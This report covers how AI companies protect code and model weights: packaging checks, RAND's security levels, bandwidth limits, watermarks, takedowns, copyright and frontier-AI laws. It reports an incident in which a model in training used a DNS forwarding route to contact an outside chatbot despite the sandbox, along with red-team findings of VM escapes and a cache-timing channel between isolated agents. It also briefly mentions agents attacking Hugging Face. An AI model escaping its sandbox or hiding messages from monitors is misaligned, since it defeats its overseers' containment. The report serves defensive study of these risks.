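A developer can give npm a list of files to leave out of a package or a list of files to include. An exclusion list goes out of date whenever the project gains a new kind of file. For example, if someone turns on source maps, npm may publish them because the old list doesn't exclude them. A list of files to include keeps them out by default.

However, an allowed list can name a whole folder, which brings the problem back. Suppose that `package.json` has this line:

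```
"files": ["dist"]
```

If the bundler writes both `cli.js` and `cli.js.map` to the `dist` folder, npm publishes both. To keep the map out, the developer has to name `dist/cli.js` rather than the whole folder.

Inspecting the finished archive catches this mistake. The command `npm pack` builds the archive without uploading it, and a release script can then compare the contents with a list that someone has approved:

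| Approved | In the archive |
|---|---|
| `package.json` | `package.json` |
| `README.md` | `README.md` |
| `LICENSE.md` | `LICENSE.md` |
| `dist/cli.js` | `dist/cli.js` |
| | `dist/cli.js.map` |

The script blocks the release if it finds a file that isn't on the list, so it can catch a source map without a specific rule for source maps. It will occasionally block a legitimate release because a developer added a file and forgot to update the list. The company should then upload the same archive that it checked, because a second build might contain something different.

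Checking file names against a list can't catch forbidden material inside an allowed file. Some bundlers can append the source map to `cli.js`, for example, so a good check also covers file contents.

VibeGuard, which Xie designed after the Claude Code leak, has five scanners that look for source maps, secrets, risky dependencies, weak packaging settings, and stray files such as private keys. The default policy blocks publication if they find any critical or high-severity problem or more than five medium ones, and it always blocks a source map that contains source text. VibeGuard runs these checks just before publication. The source map in Claude Code was a normal product of the build, so a check on code entering the repository would have missed it.

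Xie tested VibeGuard on eight small projects made for the purpose, seven with planted flaws and one clean. The results add up to 40, one for each pairing of a project with a scanner:

| | Scanner raised an alarm | Scanner raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw present | 17 | 0 |
| No flaw present | 2 | 21 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, here 17 of 19, or 89.47%. Recall is the share of flaws that the tool found, here 17 of 17, or 100%. Both false alarms came from the scanner for packaging settings. The tool blocked all seven flawed projects and passed the clean one under each of its three policies. (The paper's list of planted flaws has only 16 entries, perhaps because a stray source map in one project counted twice.)

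These figures are weak evidence of how well VibeGuard would work on real software. Xie made both the tool and the tests, so the projects contain the flaws that the tool looks for, and Xie calls the recall figure an upper bound. The tests also included only 17 flaws. Even if these were a random sample, a tool that misses 16% of such flaws would find all 17 about one time in 20.

Some of the blocking decisions were also close. The most permissive policy allows three high-severity findings. Two of the projects had four and no critical findings, so with one fewer high-severity finding, each would probably have passed under that policy.

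One of the eight projects imitates the Claude Code leak. VibeGuard found ten problems in it, and Xie concludes that an automatic scan before publication would have stopped the real leak. This is probably right, because the rule against source maps that contain source text doesn't depend on Anthropic's packaging settings, which Xie had to guess. But Anthropic blamed a manual step, and a person publishing by hand can make npm skip such scans with the option `--ignore-scripts`. The scan is harder to skip if it runs on a build server and only that server has permission to publish.

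### Secrets, access and a second approval

A secret scanner searches code for text that looks like a credential. Many Amazon access keys, for example, have 20 characters and begin with AKIA, so a simple pattern finds them. VibeGuard's scanner works this way and, as Xie admits, will miss credentials in unusual formats. Deleting an exposed credential from the current code leaves it in the repository's history, so the company has to replace the credential too.

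Companies can also make tokens expire quickly, restrict what each one opens, limit the repositories that each employee can read, and require a second person to approve changes and releases. These measures would have interrupted different incidents:

| Measure | Incident | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Secret scanning | Wondershare's exposed storage credentials | The app would have shipped without them |
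| Secret scanning | OpenAI's infected devices, May 2026 | Fewer credentials in the repositories for the attackers to take |
| Short-lived tokens | Mistral's poisoned libraries, May 2026 | The worm might have found only expired tokens |
| Tokens limited to one service | Hacktron's entry through OpenAI's forum | Forum tokens would not have worked on ChatGPT |
| Narrow repository access | Both OpenAI cases | Less code within reach of each stolen login |
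| A second person's approval | Mistral's poisoned libraries | No release without a colleague's agreement |

The Mistral entries assume that the worm used a publishing credential from the developer's device, which Mistral has not confirmed. In that case, a second approval would have been better protection than short-lived tokens, because a worm can use a fresh token within seconds. However, a second approval would not have stopped the worm from copying private repositories.

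Requiring approval helps only if the reviewer has enough information to spot a problem. At TanStack, the change that started the malicious release was a harmless fix, so a reviewer would probably have approved it.

Narrow access can also conflict with how a company organises its code. Hacktron's researchers reached a repository called Monorepo, a name that usually means a single repository for most of a company's projects. Engineers like this arrangement because they can change several projects at once, but one stolen login may expose most of the code.

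OpenAI had described such restrictions well before these incidents. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) reports that the company gave researchers and developers the least access they needed and required several people to approve access to sensitive resources. In May 2026, attackers still got into some of its repositories through two infected devices. That doesn't prove the restrictions had failed, since engineers need access to some repositories to do their work.

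None of the measures in the table would have stopped Linwei Ding at Google, since companies don't normally ask a colleague to approve each document an employee opens.

### RAND's five security levels

The most detailed public plan for protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including senior staff at leading AI companies and government security specialists. RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

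| Level | Should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, a record of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, an outside security test |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, two-person approval of sensitive code |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Weights on separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data |
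| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except in production |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from government security agencies.

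SL4 would reduce productivity and convenience more than the levels below it, but SL3 would already change researchers' daily work. They could no longer open the weights as a file and would have to use an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND warns that such an interface is hard to design. Even a function that returns a single weight would let someone copy the whole model by running it for every position. Much of the software that researchers use to debug models and study their inner workings would not meet the requirement because it needs full access to the weights.

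Alternatively, RAND would let up to 100 people run any code on the systems that hold the model's weights, with a strict limit on how much data can leave those systems. Up to 50 could work without that limit in an isolated room where storage devices are banned. No more than 20 could make copies of the weights, and each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

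RAND's experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless fewer than a few dozen people can reach them, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. They disagreed even more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed proposals, and RAND says they are not a standard.

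Practice may fall short of even the lower levels. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which would fail SL2. For the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) goes beyond RAND's outline and sets out a first version of detailed requirements for data centres.

The levels do not cover most of a development kit. RAND left source code out of its plan, and it considers a model's architecture, the design of its layers and connections, harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can remember it and many more people need to know it. A later RAND report proposes five similar levels for the techniques behind AI progress, but describes those techniques as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. According to the newsletter thezvi, security testers reached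 Anthropic's internal Slack, the chat service its staff use, in autumn 2026 through flaws in other companies' software. A company can lose a good deal of its know-how through a breach like that, even if no one reaches the weights.

### OpenAI's training environment

OpenAI published unusually detailed claims about its research systems in 2026, after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, it said it had isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions, reduced standing privileges (access that people or programs keep when they aren't using it) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used by the monitored work. In its August statement, OpenAI also mentioned "great cost and delays"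 to research.

 

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside three barriers: a sandbox that restricts the model's actions, a virtual machine around the sandbox, and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The models practise browsing on stored copies of web pages instead. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic had started limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement of 23 October.

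OpenAI built these barriers to contain its own models, but blocking outgoing traffic also hinders a thief who has got inside. The barriers would not have helped in May, when the attackers took credentials from code repositories that employees could open from their own devices.

Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolates the training of its most advanced models from the internet, but keeps some outside connections to run and monitor experiments. On 20 September, a model found that the system for looking up internet addresses was forwarding its queries to the outside, and used this to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and a person cancelled the run about two and a half hours later.

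OpenAI then set teams of its own models to attack the environment. According to the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the models found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. They did find ways out of virtual machines and a way for isolated agents to exchange messages through the timing of a processor's memory cache. OpenAI says it used the findings to strengthen its defences, but Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

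Fully disconnecting from the internet would be more disruptive. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks disconnecting AI data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

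### What a bandwidth limit protects

A thief who reaches the weights still has to move them out, which takes time because the files are so large. Suppose that a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and that the only way out is a connection of 10 megabits a second. A byte is eight bits, so the transfer takes

1.05 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 8 / 10<sup>7</sup> = 840,000 seconds, or about 9.7 days.

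For 5 GB of source code, the size that the seller claimed for Mistral's repositories, it takes

5 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 8 / 10<sup>7</sup> = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

The company has more than a week to notice someone stealing the weights but only about an hour if they are stealing the code, and the Claude Code source map would be copied out in 48 seconds.

RAND proposes much stricter limits, most of them set as a share of the weights' size. For the same model and code, they work out as follows:

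| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights (1.05 TB) | Weights cut to 4 bits each (525 GB) | Source code (5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9.7 days | 4.9 days | 67 minutes |
| 5% of the weights' size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 10 years | 35 days |
| 1% of the weights' size a year (an SL3 option) | 100 years | 50 years | 174 days |
| 400 KB an hour (RAND's example for one server) | 300 years | 150 years | 1.4 years |

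The middle column matters because a model often works nearly as well with 4 bits per weight, so a thief doesn't need to copy the remaining bits. In some models only part of the network handles each word, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous if stolen. It therefore recommends setting the limit as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

The full weights take 210 times as long to transfer as the code at any given speed. A company also can't easily put its code behind a limit on transfer speed, because engineers download and edit it all day on laptops with ordinary internet connections. Adapters and small models have the same problem as code. RAND concedes that limits may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous.

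Some of RAND's experts thought that limits on outgoing data were extremely useful and cost little, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The small amount of text such a limit can allow partly explains the second view. A yearly limit of 5% of this model's size would let a protected system send out 52.5 GB a year. At about four bytes per token of English text, that is roughly 420 tokens a second, enough for perhaps a dozen people reading answers at once. A popular chatbot would need many such systems, or a separate, looser limit for text sent to customers.

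Limits also buy time only if someone uses it. In the two and a half hours before OpenAI cancelled the run on 20 September, a 10-megabit connection could have carried 11 GB. That is about 1% of the weights in this example, but more than twice the code. (The route that the model actually found was probably far slower.)

In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had begun limiting outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its model weights. It said this helps because the weights are large.

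### Parts that have to be shipped

Limiting outgoing data does not protect a model that the company sends to customers, as the makers of many phone apps do. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 41% did not protect their models, so anyone could copy them out of the app's files. The researchers also used fairly simple methods to recover models from 66% of the apps that had some protection. If those apps were typical, about four in five of the 1,468 were open to copying.

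Encryption failed so often because the phone has to decrypt a model before running it. Someone who controls the phone can wait for the app to load the model, then copy the decrypted version from memory. Most of these models were small and the study is several years old, so the percentages may have changed, but the weakness remains wherever the customer controls the machine.

Encryption protects a model in storage or on its way to the customer, as long as the thief doesn't also get the key. RAND calls for encryption starting at security level 1 (SL1) and, starting at SL2, for keeping the keys in a dedicated system that controls who can use them. An ordinary phone app doesn't keep the key separate, because the app needs it to work.

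A secure enclave is meant to close this gap. The model's maker can release the key only to an enclave that passes remote attestation. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this approach for weights, but RAND noted in 2024 that the versions for graphics processors did not protect against physical attacks. On phones, the protected area usually has little memory and often can't use the fast processors that models need, so some designs put only part of a model inside it and leave the rest readable.

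The most reliable choice is to keep the component on the vendor's own server, so that customers receive answers but never the weights, the classifier or the code. The vendor then pays for the computing behind every request, and the product stops working without a connection. Customers also have to send their data to the vendor, which would rule out this option for some hospitals and law firms. A customer can still train an imitation on the answers, so RAND suggests watching for unusual numbers of queries.

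For an agent harness, a sensible compromise is to keep planning, unreleased features and anything commercially sensitive on the server.

### Marks that trace a leaked copy

A company that can't prevent copying may still want to know whose copy leaked. A file's hash changes with any modification, so the company needs a mark that remains after the kit is modified.

One method is to train the model to give a particular answer to a secret phrase. This harmless backdoor serves as a fingerprint. If a suspect model gives the right answer to the phrase, it probably descends from the owner's. A company can plant a different phrase in each customer's copy to find out which customer leaked it.

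In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted fingerprints in 11 models without harming normal behaviour, and report that the marks withstood fine-tuning that changes only a small number of weights. Merging a marked model with others is a harder test, and a realistic one, since hobbyists merged copies of Mistral's leaked miqu model. In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Cong, Ran and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of fingerprint survived merging, but a watermark hidden in the rounding of the weights did not.

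These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern people who modified a model for reasons other than removing its watermark. Someone trying to remove it may be more successful. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2022) attacked a range of watermarks for image-recognition models and concluded that none was robust in practice. Watermarks for language models may be more robust, but it would be unwise to rely on that. The owner may also have to reveal the secret phrase to prove a claim, and once the phrase is known, a thief who offers the model as a service can filter it out.

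Mistral's chief executive knew where the miqu leak had come from, but did not say whether the watermark had told him.

Marks in source code are easier to lose. A company could vary the comments and variable names in each customer's copy, but compression strips out the comments and many of the names, and an AI rewrite, which took hours for Claude Code, could remove the rest. A more promising option is to plant a password in the code that gives no access but sets off an alarm when someone tries it. RAND describes a similar trap for weights, in which a fake copy sits on a badly protected server that no employee uses, but says many experts consider such traps ineffective. They work only if the thief uses what was planted, and someone who only wants to read the code has no reason to try the password.

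## What can the law do after a leak, and what must companies do before one?

After a leak, a company can use copyright law to get exact copies removed from websites within hours. It has a weaker claim against rewritten versions and against people who have already learned how the code works. The laws that require AI companies to guard against leaks apply mainly to the largest developers and mostly concern models, especially their weights. They did not require Anthropic to keep Claude Code's source code secret.

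### The takedown and its correction

Anthropic relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998. It shields a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if the site removes material when the copyright owner complains in the proper form. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* describes the procedure:

1. The owner checks that the material infringes and that the copying isn't fair use (an exception that allows some copying without permission), then sends GitHub a sworn notice.
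2. GitHub gives the user about one business day to remove the material. If the owner claims that the entire repository infringes, GitHub skips this step and disables it.
3. The user can send a counter-notice explaining that the removal was a mistake.
4. The owner then has 10 to 14 days to file a lawsuit. Otherwise, GitHub restores the repository.

GitHub checks that a takedown notice is complete but doesn't judge whether the claim is right. It has a strong incentive to comply because a single claim can carry damages of up to $150,000.

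PiunikaWeb reports that Anthropic's notice named the repository nirholas/claude-code and claimed that all of it infringed, so the repository's owner did not get the usual day to make changes. The notice also covered the repository's forks. GitHub normally expects the copyright owner to list each infringing fork. But it may disable an entire network of more than 100 repositories if the copyright owner swears to have reviewed a representative number and to believe that all or most infringe as much as the original. Anthropic made that claim, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories.

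Anthropic had used the same wording after its earlier leak. In a March 2025 notice, it listed fewer than 200 forks of another copy of Claude Code, but GitHub (2025) disabled 438 repositories.

In 2026, the takedown claim wrongly covered forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, and their developers received notices. One developer, known as Theo, had no leaked code in his fork, only a proposed edit to a skill. GitHub's system most likely linked the leaked copy to Anthropic's official repository, which would have put the legitimate forks in the same network. Cherny said that Anthropic had not intended to remove those forks and was working with GitHub to fix the problem.

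Jenkins (2026) reports in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* that Anthropic narrowed its takedown request within hours to one repository and 96 forks. Those 97 are about 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled. Complaints from owners of legitimate forks explain the change better than the number of copies, which CPO Magazine suggests made Anthropic back off.

Despite the title of Jenkins's article, 8,100 is the number of repositories, not notices. One notice can affect many repositories. In 2025, according to GitHub figures Jenkins cites, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

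The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz probably overstated the case when he called the removal of legitimate forks illegal. The DMCA makes senders of takedown notices pay damages if they knowingly misrepresent that material infringes, so an honest mistake is unlikely to make them liable. Jenkins mentions a proposal from developers that senders pay a refundable deposit. A deposit might discourage careless notices from small senders, but it would have to be large to affect a company like Anthropic.

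Developers' rewritten versions stayed online after the narrower notice. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a personal blog post on wshoffner.dev, also mentions copies on decentralised platforms that don't respond to takedown notices.

### Does copyright protect code that an AI wrote?

US copyright protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court applied this rule to a picture whose owner had named an AI system as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. This left the ruling in place without endorsing it, as Evren points out in *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote*. As of spring 2026, no court had applied the rule to code from an AI tool.

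Claude wrote much of Claude Code, and Jenkins quotes a reported figure of around 90%. This is a problem for Anthropic because the US Copyright Office refuses protection where the AI system, rather than a person, determines the expressive parts of a work. Suppose an engineer asks Claude for a module that limits how often users can send requests. Claude plans it and writes five files, and the engineer runs the tests and accepts the result. Evren thinks code accepted word for word like this probably has no copyright protection.

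Anthropic could answer that its engineers did more than that. They may have chosen the architecture, rejected some of Claude's proposals and reorganised others. Evren thinks code that people substantially redirected is probably protected, though nobody knows how much direction is enough. In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, an artist who used more than 600 prompts to make a picture is challenging the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. The court had not ruled when Evren wrote.

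Copyright can also protect only part of a work. For the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Copyright Office registered the author's text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual AI-generated pictures. By analogy, Anthropic might have rights in the passages its engineers wrote and in the way they organised the program, even if it had none in the rest.

If people wrote only 10% of the 512,000 lines, anyone who republished the whole codebase still copied about 51,000 lines of human work. Anthropic's notice against exact copies was therefore probably sound, even though the law on the AI-written 90% is unsettled. Who wrote the code matters more when someone takes only a few files or changes the code substantially.

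AI authorship would also matter in a lawsuit. A takedown notice doesn't require a registered copyright, but an American company normally has to apply for registration before it can sue, and applicants must disclose any substantial AI-generated material. If a developer sent a counter-notice, Anthropic would have to sue to keep the code offline, and it might then have to explain which parts of its product Claude had written.

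Model weights raise a similar difficulty. People choose the training data and design the training process, but a program calculates the weights. A company whose weights leaked might therefore have a weaker copyright claim over them than over its hand-written source code, although the weights are worth far more.

### Does a rewrite in another language infringe?

Copyright protects a programmer's expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Anyone may write a coding agent that requires approval before running a command or consolidates its memory overnight. But a translation of someone else's code is a derivative work, which requires the owner's permission. Both rules are settled, but most rewrites fall somewhere between reusing ideas and translating code.

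Suppose a leaked function checks a shell command in twelve steps. A Python version with the same twelve steps, in the same order and with the same names, is close to a translation and could well infringe. A programmer who knows only that the product checks commands before running them, and works out a new way to do it, has copied only an idea, which copyright doesn't protect. Cases are harder when a new version keeps the overall structure but changes the details. Courts then set aside the parts that copyright doesn't protect, such as methods and steps required for efficiency, and compare what remains.

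Companies that want to imitate a program safely often use a clean room. One team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the software company Altai had its program rewritten by programmers who had not seen the disputed code, and the court found that the new version did not infringe.

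Sigrid Jin's rewrite, Claw-Code, fits this pattern less neatly. According to Jenkins, Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python. The project's maintainers say independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code in it. Jenkins replies that this claim is legally untested without a direct comparison of the two programs. If an AI agent read the leaked files and then wrote the Python, the project lacked the separation between reader and writer that a clean room requires.

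An agent that never opened the files might still have been trained on the code. Evren describes a dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects how text is encoded. A developer used Claude to rewrite it and released the result under a looser licence, arguing that the rewrite was a clean-room version. Critics objected that Claude may have learned from the original. No court has ruled on the argument. Calling the process a clean room is unlikely to help if the output reproduces long passages word for word.

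Whether the Claw-Code rewrite infringes Anthropic's copyright depends on how much of Anthropic's protected expression it contains. If an AI wrote nearly all of Claw-Code, its makers may have no copyright in it, but that doesn't show that they copied anything protected. Jenkins seems to combine these two questions in thinking that Claw-Code probably lacks originality, which would make it a derivative work.

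If Claw-Code does contain copyrighted code from the original, its makers could still argue fair use. Courts have allowed companies to copy code while studying how to make compatible products. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court also allowed Google to reuse the part of Java that programmers already knew how to call, so that they could apply their skills on a new platform. Claw-Code's makers have a weaker case because their product does much the same job as the original and may compete with it. The Supreme Court gave more weight to whether a copy serves the same purpose as the original in its 2023 *Warhol* decision.

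Claw-Code was still online when Jenkins wrote on 30 April 2026, but this doesn't show that Anthropic accepts it as lawful. The company may have judged that suing would do it more harm than good, particularly if the court might rule on Anthropic's own copyright.

### When does leaked code stop being a trade secret?

Trade secret law can protect ideas and methods that copyright doesn't, but only while they remain secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must be valuable because it isn't generally known and others can't readily discover it by proper means, which include reverse engineering.

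Courts have fairly consistently treated material that spreads online as no longer secret. In a 1995 case about Church of Scientology documents, a federal court in Virginia held that information posted on the internet was effectively in the public domain. A California appeals court was more careful in a 2004 case about code for decrypting DVDs. It refused to keep a ban on publishing the code in place because so many people already had it, but said that a brief or obscure posting would not necessarily end secrecy.

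Under that test, Anthropic has probably lost most of its trade secrets in the leaked code. Copies spread within hours, and journalists described the unreleased features in detail. A competitor could also argue that Anthropic's precautions were not reasonable, because it had exposed an earlier version in much the same way.

Anthropic's best argument depends on timing. The Act can also apply to people who use a secret they know someone disclosed by accident, if they knew this before materially changing their position. A competitor that downloaded the package in the first hour could hardly claim it thought Anthropic meant to publish it. But Anthropic would have to show that the code was still secret when the competitor used it, which would get harder with every new copy. The leak did not affect the secrecy of anything outside the package, such as the software on Anthropic's servers.

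Mistral is in a stronger position because thieves took its code, and advertising the names of some repositories doesn't reveal their contents. Anyone who buys the archive from a criminal forum has good reason to know it is stolen. If the thieves publish everything, they remain liable for the theft, but Mistral will find it much harder to stop strangers from using what they read. Prosecutors can also act before a secret becomes public, as they did against Linwei Ding.

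A company that can't show it took reasonable precautions to protect its source code may lose its trade secret claim against a thief as well as against the public. Companies therefore have a financial reason to protect their code even where no AI safety law requires it.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Among other topics, the plan must cover cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company (Mayer Brown, 2025). The company must update the plan at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine,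 *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

The law covers both theft and tampering, but it doesn't set a minimum standard of security. Each company chooses its own measures and must follow the ones it publishes. The requirement on model weights doesn't cover source code, system prompts or safety classifiers. A company may have to describe a classifier as one of its measures against catastrophic risk, but that doesn't require it to keep the classifier's code secret.

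Its reporting rule is narrower still. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists accessing, modifying or removing a frontier model's weights without authorisation as possible "critical safety incidents". But under the final law these count only if they result in death or bodily injury, so this provision would not require a company to report the theft of a model if no one was hurt. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

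New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state. Davis Polk writes that the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their cybersecurity practices and report safety incidents within 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits outside audits and whistleblower protections.

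The 2025 version covered a broader range of incidents. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that these included a critical failure of technical or organisational controls, such as those that limit people's ability to modify a model. That wording could have covered some of the control components around the weights. Legislators then repealed and replaced the whole article, as the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows.

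Both states impose duties on the companies that train the largest models, but intruders can also reach weights through other companies. Fireworks AI mostly runs models that others developed, so it may not count as a frontier developer, and Mistral may be too small for the heaviest duties. *California SB 53* (2025) finds that smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may be needed.

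### The European rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a tenth of the California threshold, and the company's revenue doesn't matter. The company behind such a model must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This wording is broader than "weights", though it doesn't clearly extend to a separate program such as an agent harness.

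A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how companies can comply. Signatories must state which kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including insiders, and protect unreleased weights until they publish or securely delete them. A model is exempt from these security commitments if a more capable one is available for download. A company whose model trails the best open ones could therefore rely on the exemption even if the weights contained valuable methods or customers' data.

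Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights, within five days if it amounts to a serious incident. The European Commission has been able to fine these companies since 2 August 2026, and it requested information about security practices that month.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
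|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations with over $500 million in revenue | Large developers of frontier models in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| What they must protect or describe | Protection of unreleased weights | Cybersecurity practices | The model and its physical infrastructure |
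| Time to report | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | Five days for a serious breach, under the code |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, as the governor announced | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The California fine would be a minor expense for such a company, so the published plan may matter more, because customers and journalists can compare it with what the company actually did.

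Client software comes under a different European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. An intruder who put malware into a commercial coding agent could trigger this duty, even if no model was involved. The Claude Code leak probably would not have triggered it, because accidentally publishing source code does not in itself alter the product or show that anyone is exploiting a flaw. From December 2027, the same law will also require manufacturers to design their products securely.

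### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Published weights were exempt. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

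The government can still impose export controls on particular models. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 took effect without a general licensing rule of that kind. These controls restrict where a company may send a model or who may use it. They could add to the charges against someone who smuggles stolen weights abroad, but would not help the company recover the copies.
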